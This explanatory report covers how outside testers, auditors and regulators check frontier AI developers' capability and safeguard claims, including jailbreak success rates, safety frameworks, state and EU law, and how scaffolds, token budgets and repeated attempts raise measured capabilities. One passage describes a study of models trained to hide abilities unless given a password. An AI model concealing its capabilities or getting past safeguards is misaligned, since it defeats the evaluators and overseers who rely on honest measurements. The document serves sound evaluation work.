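# Independent tests of released AI models that contradict developers' capability and safeguard claims

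## What do developers claim about their models, and who checks after release?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publicly make claims about what each new model can do and how well they have protected it against misuse. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from tests the companies run themselves before release. After release, university researchers, security firms, government institutes, auditors and reporters can also test the model. Some of them have obtained answers or measured abilities that do not seem to fit the developer's claims. How serious a mismatch is depends a good deal on exactly what the developer claimed, and some developers' claims are much stronger than others.

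Developers' most formal claims rest on a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic issued an early one in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit testing organisation that had proposed such frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still calls the company's framework voluntary, though GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on such documents.

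Frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks. METR found that they most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot that helps a scammer write better letters may badly embarrass its developer without falling under that framework.

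### From tests to release

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give a person with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. Developers also use thresholds to decide when to test further and when to pause or restrict development, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

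Thresholds for misuse often depend on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot gives no uplift by repeating an encyclopedia article to someone who already has the encyclopedia, but it may give a lot by identifying why that person's experiment keeps failing.

Safeguards are measures to stop people from using a model for harm. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and banning accounts. Many developers add a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that scans requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. For instance, a classifier might stop the main model partway through an answer about growing a pathogen.

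Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff first run automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a capability threshold. They put the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reads the report and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert testers. If the model is over the threshold, staff then write a Safeguards Report describing how severe harm could occur, the measures against each route to harm, and how well those measures work. The group decides whether the remaining risk is small enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*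 (2026). The broad sequence of assessing capabilities and then safeguards is common across the industry, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025).

The result is a determination, the developer's formal conclusion that a model has or has not reached a threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate. An example is "This model has not reached our biological-weapons threshold". A determination requires judgement as well as test scores. OpenAI bases its own on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February 2026, on the web page that records changes to its policy, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and called for assessments "more subjective than we would like". An outsider who gets a higher score on one test therefore challenges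 part of the evidence for a determination, but does not necessarily overturn it.

Test results also depend heavily on elicitation, the work testers do to draw out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A model that fails to repair a program when asked once may succeed if the tester lets it run the program and try twenty times. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, but the company still regards any one-time result as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. OpenAI has therefore allowed for later, higher results in general terms, but it is hard to tell when such a result is high enough to change the determination.

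On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", its highest cybersecurity threshold. Astra then scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI determined in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT‑6 Astra.

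At release, a developer usually publishes a system card, a long report on the model's tests, and opens the model to customers. Each deployment surface, or route by which people reach the model (a consumer app, a programming interface, a cloud provider), has its own settings and safeguards. When OpenAI's monitor flags a task that Astra is carrying out, a user of the ChatGPT app may get a chance to review the action and continue, but on the programming interface the task stops outright. OpenAI also published Astra's cyber scores for a special access programme, not for the default product. Developers also update models over time, so a test of one snapshot, a fixed and dated version of a model, may be of little use for judging the next. A May snapshot and a June one can be sold under the same name.

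Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Users with their own copy can remove its refusals, and the developer can't stop them by banning an account. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models fared worst in an independent comparison of how models behave when they act on their own.

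### Three kinds of claim

When people say that a test contradicts a developer, they may mean the developer's claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, its claim that the model's safeguards are adequate, or a looser claim about how safe or robust the product is. Each kind of claim takes different evidence to refute.

A claim about capability fails only if someone shows the model, or a person using it, doing what the developer had ruled out, at the level set by the threshold. After OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, a researcher who got Astra to break into a well-defended browser would have confirmed the company's position. The wording of 7 August, "We cannot rule it out", is weaker still, because neither a success nor a failure in an outside test would contradict it.

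Claims about safeguards attract more outside testing, largely because anyone with an account can test them. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour, such as answering a single forbidden question, and universal if it unlocks a whole class, such as helping with nearly any hacking request. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. If every request not refused counts as answered, the attack success rates are 8.5% and 41%.

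Developers seldom promise that their safeguards are unbreakable, and a safeguard can be adequate without being so. Anthropic expects to keep its protections against weapons misuse strong, but does not guarantee that they will stop attackers who continually adapt. OpenAI's framework also allows for a model giving a harmful answer, provided that monitoring catches the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. A tester who stops after getting a harmful answer has bypassed the refusals and classifiers, but may have learned nothing about the monitoring. How much a jailbreak counts against a claim of adequacy depends on how much effort it took to find, how much restricted content it unlocks and how useful the answers are to someone who means harm.

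Developers also make looser claims, often on the same page as the formal ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model meets the Critical threshold, and also describes it as "significantly more robust than its predecessors" and "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". These statements compare a new model with an old one and set no level that either must reach. Many readers will take "significantly safer" to mean "safe", which is one reason a jailbreak published the following week looks like a refutation. Outsiders can test the comparison most directly by running both models on the same tasks with the same scoring and budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets those conditions for a controlled comparison, but also accepts comparisons that give each system its own optimised set-up, provided that the report labels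 them as such.

### Who does the testing

The case for outside testing starts with developers' incentives. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, the AI auditor Rumman Chowdhury objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, add that developers test at one moment while users and attackers keep changing, and conclude that self-evaluation cannot ensure safety. Their argument is a good reason to check developers' results, but it does not show that any particular result is wrong. Not all companies commit to such checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework half marks for replication because the developer promised to share materials and consult experts but did not commit to letting third parties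 reproduce or audit its results.

Some outside testers work with the developer's cooperation. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has given testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some testers, the model's written reasoning. In return, testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay them regardless of the result, and some decline. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes going further by giving testers more than 20 working days for a test and showing them the settings at which a developer's filters activate.

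Others buy access through ordinary accounts, face the same safeguards as any customer and publish without asking permission. When a model refuses a request, they often cannot tell whether it is capable of the task, so their tests are weak evidence that a model is harmless. The tests are more useful for showing what a person with bad intentions would encounter. Testers who cooperate with developers have deeper access to the model, but the version they examine before release may differ from the one customers later get. What they can publish may also depend on whether the version is public. One contract excerpt that OpenAI released lifts the confidentiality rule for non-commercial research on publicly available versions.

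Academics usually work with ordinary accounts or open-weight models, know how to design experiments, and have months to spend on them. They want to publish, which is easier when a model fails in a striking way than when it passes a test.

Red teams are specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Non-profits such as METR and security companies such as Irregular have tested OpenAI's models before release. Red teams tend to be more skilled at elicitation than most academics but often have less time. Many depend on developers for access, and some for income. A firm that works without a contract may want the publicity from a successful attack.

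Government institutes can have both access granted by developers and technical staff of their own. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits their testing with concrete improvements to the company's systems. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was founded in November 2024 and has ten members. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) includes supporting "confident adoption" of AI in the network's stated purpose, so these governments want people to use the technology as well as to know its dangers.

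The word "auditor" covers two different jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it to mean outsiders who verify a developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. Government auditors may not have that access. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

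Journalists generally have an ordinary account, a deadline and no special skill in attacking models, so they may need outside experts to judge the answers. They look for what matters to readers, which may not be what a framework measures. Their lack of skill can make a result more worrying, because it suggests many other people could get the same answers.

### A result that is true, alarming and no contradiction

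Suppose a company called Calder has a threshold for chemical weapons: its model must not give novices substantial uplift towards making a weapon that could kill thousands. Before release, Calder asks two groups of novices to plan how to make such a weapon on paper, one using the model and the other using only a search engine. The groups do about equally well. Calder concludes that the model has not reached the threshold and advertises it as "our safest yet".

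A month later, a university team with ordinary accounts sends the model 200 requests about poisons. The model answers 70 of them, an attack success rate of 35%, and a toxicologist on the team says several answers could help someone kill a relative. A newspaper reports this accurately, and readers have good reason to be alarmed. But the team did not test Calder's determination, which was about mass-casualty weapons and what novices gain from the model over a search engine. The results would not contradict even the advertisement if Calder's previous model answered 90 of the same requests. The team would have evidence against the determination if it repeated the novice trial with better elicitation and the group with the model produced workable plans that the search-engine group could not.

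Much of the public argument over cases like this runs together three questions that need separate answers.

An outside test can show whether a developer's claim was wrong only if it covers the same model, the same capability or safeguard, and the level that the developer named. The university team's test does not meet all three conditions.

Calder's threshold leaves out single poisonings, which most people would want the company to prevent. That is a serious criticism of the framework, but Calder's determination may still be correct by that threshold.

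Adherence means that a developer did what its framework says it will do. If Calder had promised the novice trial and never run it, that would be a failure of adherence whatever the model can do. Chatbot answers are weak evidence of adherence, and test records and their dates are much stronger. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, but they were departures from its procedure whether or not the model was dangerous. A developer can also follow every step and still reach the wrong conclusion about its model.

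## What do safety frameworks promise that a test could contradict?

An outside test can contradict a safety framework only where the developer has committed to something an outsider can measure. Developers do this to varying degrees. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their capability thresholds in some detail, but mostly with words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", so almost any test result is open to dispute.

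Developers also revise their promises. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, the fifth version that year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it to Astra in September 2026, although a rewrite was under way. Anyone comparing a test with a framework needs the version in force when the developer made its determination.

### How much help counts as dangerous

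OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning help they could not have had without the model. The company measures this against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An outside test might instead give its comparison group a 2026 search engine that writes AI summaries. If the group using the model does no better, the model may still have reached OpenAI's threshold, because the comparison group had help that nobody had in 2021.

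Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and also deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A test that covers only the laboratory stage therefore addresses only part of the threshold. Neither company puts a figure on "meaningful" or "significantly". If 8% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without it, a critic and the developer could disagree about whether the difference was significant.

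A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, sorts capabilities into tiers with examples. A Tier 1 model gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts. One example is "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters". Tier 2 has the same wording as the High threshold, and its examples include advice that is comparable to talking to an expert, hard for a non-specialist to find, and good enough for successful troubleshooting. So a tester who gets a detailed protocol out of a chatbot may have found something OpenAI already places in its lowest tier. To contradict a claim that the model is below Tier 2, the tester would have to show that the protocol helps a novice who gets stuck.

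Cyber thresholds are somewhat easier to test, because a computer attack either works or fails. OpenAI defines its Critical level partly as the ability, without human intervention, to find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. Outsiders can count successes, though OpenAI does not say how many systems qualify as "many". Meta has described one of its catastrophic outcomes more concretely, in the version quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, as the fully automated takeover of a company-sized network whose software is fully patched and whose users log in with multi-factor authentication. A security team could build such a network and see whether the model takes it over.

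Outsiders may be unable to check a threshold even when it contains numbers. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Only Anthropic has most of the records needed to check either condition. In July 2026 the company clarified that the second condition would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. An outside study showing that Claude makes researchers much faster would therefore not contradict a determination that the model is below the threshold.

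### How hard the developer must try

When a developer promises strong elicitation, outsiders can check its elicitation as well as the threshold itself. OpenAI commits to using the best tools, including scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. It aims to match what its assumed attacker could extract from the model. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the testing should include further training, since attackers could do that too.

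If an outside team doubled the score OpenAI reported by using a scaffold that was public before the model's release, that would be good evidence that OpenAI fell short of its own standard, even if the higher score were still below the threshold. The same result with a scaffold invented three months after release would be much weaker evidence, because OpenAI promises only to monitor new techniques and reassess "as needed".

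Anthropic's policy used to be more specific. The first version, from 2023, included using 1% of computing power for elicitation and leaving a sixfold safety buffer below the threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries, because, it said, specific methods go out of date. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish what it finds, but sets no standard for elicitation. An outsider who elicits much greater capabilities from Claude than Anthropic did can fairly criticise the company's evidence, but would struggle to show that it broke a specific promise.

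*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measured how common this vagueness is. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, one researcher initially scored every framework, and others reviewed the scores for consistency. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

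| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |

The second column covers how companies define the risk they will accept and turn it into measurable thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, usually because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions. The researchers concluded that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

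The scores are low partly because the benchmark sets a high standard. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%. The researchers also graded what companies wrote, so a careful company could score badly if its document lacked detail. They graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten.

### What makes safeguards adequate

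OpenAI promises that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at the High level. For each plausible route to harm, staff can argue that users can't get past the refusals, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and set a pass mark. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes about safeguards, so a tester who finds an attack success rate of, say, 12% may have no pass mark to compare it with.

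The same framework contains a promise that is easier to check. OpenAI says that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. A well-documented jailbreak report should start that process. If a tester reports a jailbreak, gets no reply, and finds that it still works months later, they have some reason to ask whether the review took place.

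Anthropic commits to keeping classifiers against chemical and biological misuse that are at least as robust as its first filters for this purpose, the original "Constitutional Classifiers". Testing this properly would require running the same attacks against the old and new filters. The company also expects to be able to argue strongly that jailbreaks are difficult to use "reliably" and "sustainably", so a tester would need to measure how often a jailbreak works and for how long. A jailbreak that unlocks most weapons questions for several weeks would be strong evidence against Anthropic's position, but one that works once and fails the next day is weak evidence.

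Anthropic's earlier promise was firmer. In May 2025 it still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. According to GovAI, the first version also committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. An outsider who shows that Claude falls short of an industry recommendation has not shown that Anthropic broke a promise.

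Other developers have also made their standards depend on competitors. Google DeepMind said its adoption of its own protocols "may depend" on whether others adopted similar ones (quoted in Stein-Perlman, 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*). OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Without such an announcement, OpenAI can't easily use a rival's behaviour to excuse weak safeguards.

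Stein-Perlman also found that Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about how its safeguards against biological misuse worked or how robust they were. Outsiders could attack the model but had no stated level of robustness to compare their results with.

### Why a number is easier to contradict

xAI, the developer of Grok, did give a number. In its August 2025 framework it made answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries a condition for deploying a model. The company may have changed the limit since. In the same month it reported that Grok 4 did much better than that even without filters, answering 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% with a jailbreak, according to Stein-Perlman.

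A tester can compare a measured rate directly with such a limit. If Grok answered 20 of 200 restricted queries, its rate would be 10%. A model whose true rate was 5% would answer 20 or more less than one time in a hundred, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Small tests are much less convincing, because the same model would answer two or more of 20 queries about one time in four.

The number still depends on which queries count as restricted. Stein-Perlman noted that Grok did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent and called xAI's claims dubious, but said the company might have deliberately made its safeguards narrow. A tester who picks only the questions Grok is most likely to answer will also measure a higher rate than one who samples evenly. xAI could reasonably object to a rate measured that way, but it would have trouble objecting if the tester used xAI's own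 questions, on the same deployment surface, with the same rule for what counts as an answer.

A low answer rate can also be the wrong thing to promise. A model that answers only 1% of requests might still give a capable attacker the one answer they need. xAI's limit is easier to contradict than "sufficiently minimize", but meeting it would be weaker evidence that the risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that xAI's draft framework also included specific capability thresholds, but the final version did not.

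### What the frameworks leave out

Many alarming results concern harms that no framework threshold covers. OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion from that list in April 2025 and now handles it through other policies. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The table below shows where some typical findings would fall.

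| What an outside test finds | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real help for novices with a known biological weapon | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Working attacks on unknown software flaws | Covered | No separate threshold | Covered |
| Help with a radiological device | Under study, no threshold | No threshold | Covered, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
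| A campaign to manipulate an election | Left to other policies | No threshold | Covered, but without tiers |
| Instructions for a conventional bomb | No category | No threshold | No category |
| Sexual images of a real person | No category | No threshold | No category |

OpenAI never promised in its Preparedness Framework to measure whether its models help people make conventional bombs, or to hold back a model that does. A chatbot that gives usable bomb instructions has probably broken its developer's usage policy, and someone could die as a result. OpenAI also made no such promise about sexual images, insults, fraud or most of the other misconduct that usage policies forbid. These failures can still contradict a developer's statement that its product is safe, and other laws may apply to them.

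They can also be indirect evidence about a framework. If the same filters block both bomb-making and biological questions, a jailbreak that gets past them on bomb-making might also work on biology. The tester would have to check, since developers often apply their strongest classifiers only to the most dangerous subjects.

### When a broken promise becomes a legal matter

California has turned some framework promises into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

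The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or conduct of that kind that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
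- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The Act's threshold is far lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it still excludes conventional explosives and information that anyone can find in much the same form without an AI model. If a reporter gets a chatbot to repeat material from a chemistry textbook, the Act probably doesn't cover it.

The Act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A developer that called its safeguards adequate after serious testing would therefore have a defence if someone later broke them. The defence would be weaker if the developer repeated the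 claim after receiving evidence that they had been broken.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A researcher with a damaging result can publish it or send it to the attorney general. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is still legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework.

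The legal force of a promise also depends on which document contains it. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. But OpenAI designates the newer document as its framework under the Californian Act. Anthropic likewise handles the Act's requirements in separate compliance documents. A developer that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy may therefore not breach its duty to follow a framework, although a false public statement about the policy could still be unlawful.

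New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so developers could not have breached it by anything they released or said in 2026.

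The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of harm. It defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

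Under its European commitments, OpenAI will reassess a model and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". It also lists external research among the evidence it uses. An outside test could provide those grounds without proving that OpenAI's original judgment was wrong at the time.

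## Why do two tests of the same model find different capabilities?

Two testers can give the same model the same tasks and get very different scores, because a score also depends on how much help and how many attempts each tester allows. A developer might allow one attempt and 2 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), while an outside team might allow fifty attempts and use better software. If the model succeeds only in the outside team's test, the developer may have tested too lightly, or the outside team may have used money and tools that no realistic attacker has. To judge which is more likely, it helps to know how much extra attempts, more tokens and better software each raise the score.

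### From a question to an agent

The easiest method is to reword the prompt. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can find the flaw that makes a program crash. They can ask it directly, or tell it to trace the program's inputs and check its answer before replying. They can also add worked examples, such as three other crashing programs with the flaws explained. Examples mostly show the model what kind of answer the tester wants, so they help most when it already has the skill.

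In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested how well such methods could draw out the ability without it. Giving the models examples worked fairly well, and training them further worked best. Because the researchers had hidden the abilities themselves, they knew what a perfect method would find, which testers of a commercial model never know.

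Tools let a model do things that it can't do by writing text alone, such as running a program or searching the web. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and set a very small model to find them. With pattern-matching software, hand-made test inputs and a crash detector around it, the system found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, the model could not trigger any of the flaws and pointed to the right line for only two. The researchers had tuned the system on these same nine flaws, and they attribute nearly all of its success to the conventional tools, so the score of nine out of nine doesn't measure what the model can do alone.

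Researchers call a model running in a scaffold an agent. In ReAct, a simple and common scaffold, the model takes an action and uses the result to choose the next one. More elaborate scaffolds use one copy of the model to make a plan, another to carry it out and a third to check the work.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction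 that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

Other comparisons have found much smaller effects. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither product did significantly better than METR's general-purpose scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the scaffold moved success rates by no more than 8 points, although it changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

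The effect of scaffolding may also have shrunk over time. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the best scaffolds from outside developers with a basic one on a software engineering benchmark. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40%, but the gap later showed signs of narrowing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less or the benchmark had become too easy to show the difference.

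An outside team that uses a new scaffold and beats the developer's score shouldn't assume that the scaffold caused the difference. It can check by rerunning the same model with the developer's scaffold, if the developer has published it.

### More tokens

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write before the test stops. AISI and the security company Irregular found that the usual limits had become too low for tests of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase could move a model past a capability threshold.

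When a test's token budget is low, models fail the hardest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens. AISI measures this effect with a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a given reliability. For the most capable models AISI had tested, its *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14, at 80% reliability. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

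Results in other fields are more mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain in percentage points from three changes to the test.

| Benchmark | Raising the usual token limit | Allowing repeated answers | Splitting one long run into ten short ones |
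|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

The averages hide large differences between models, and the mathematics results come from only twelve problems. Still, the first column suggests that a bigger token budget can raise scores a lot or hardly at all. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual limits are already high (up to 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro). AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. A developer that stopped at 1 million would have missed most of that gain, but very little of it remained beyond 7 million. METR likewise found that giving Opus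 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

### More attempts

A model that rarely succeeds at a task may still succeed if it gets enough attempts. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and a 64% chance in 50 attempts.

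A developer that tried ten times would therefore have an 82% chance of seeing no success, and would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An outside team that tried fifty times would probably succeed at least once. Both could report their findings accurately and appear to contradict each other.

Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If a task has ten steps and every step must go right, a model that is 90% reliable at each step completes the task 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 97% reliability per step, it completes the task 74% of the time. A scaffold that catches a few more mistakes could make that difference. Allowing more attempts could have a similar effect, since the less reliable model would succeed at least once in three full attempts 72% of the time.

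All these figures assume that every attempt or step has the same chance of success, regardless of how earlier ones turned out. This is often untrue in real tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group. If a model averaged 2% because it always solved 2 tasks in 100 and never solved the other 98, fifty attempts at each would still solve only 2. The formula therefore needs the success rate for one particular task, not an average over a benchmark.

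Steps in a task aren't independent either. An agent that notices a mistake can fix it, so it may do better than 35%. Repeated attacks may succeed less often than the formula predicts, because a failed attack can alert the defenders, who then block the next one.

### Picking the right answer

Getting fifty attempts from a model helps only if the user can tell which one worked. A hacker can often check by running each attack, but a novice with fifty different laboratory protocols may have to try them to find out which is right, and that could take months.

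Brown and colleagues, cited in METR's (2026) review of ways to measure ability, found that in general tests, models solved more problems as the number of samples grew, even by a factor of ten thousand, when software could check the answers. Without such checks, common ways of choosing an answer, such as taking a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred samples.

The large gains in the last column of the table need similar care. Splitting one long run of HealthBench into ten short ones raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, but a run counted as a success if it passed a rubric written by doctors. A patient with ten conflicting answers would not have that rubric to help choose between them. In a small trial, McFadyen and colleagues found that using another AI model to choose the best answer could often achieve much of the gain, though only on some benchmarks.

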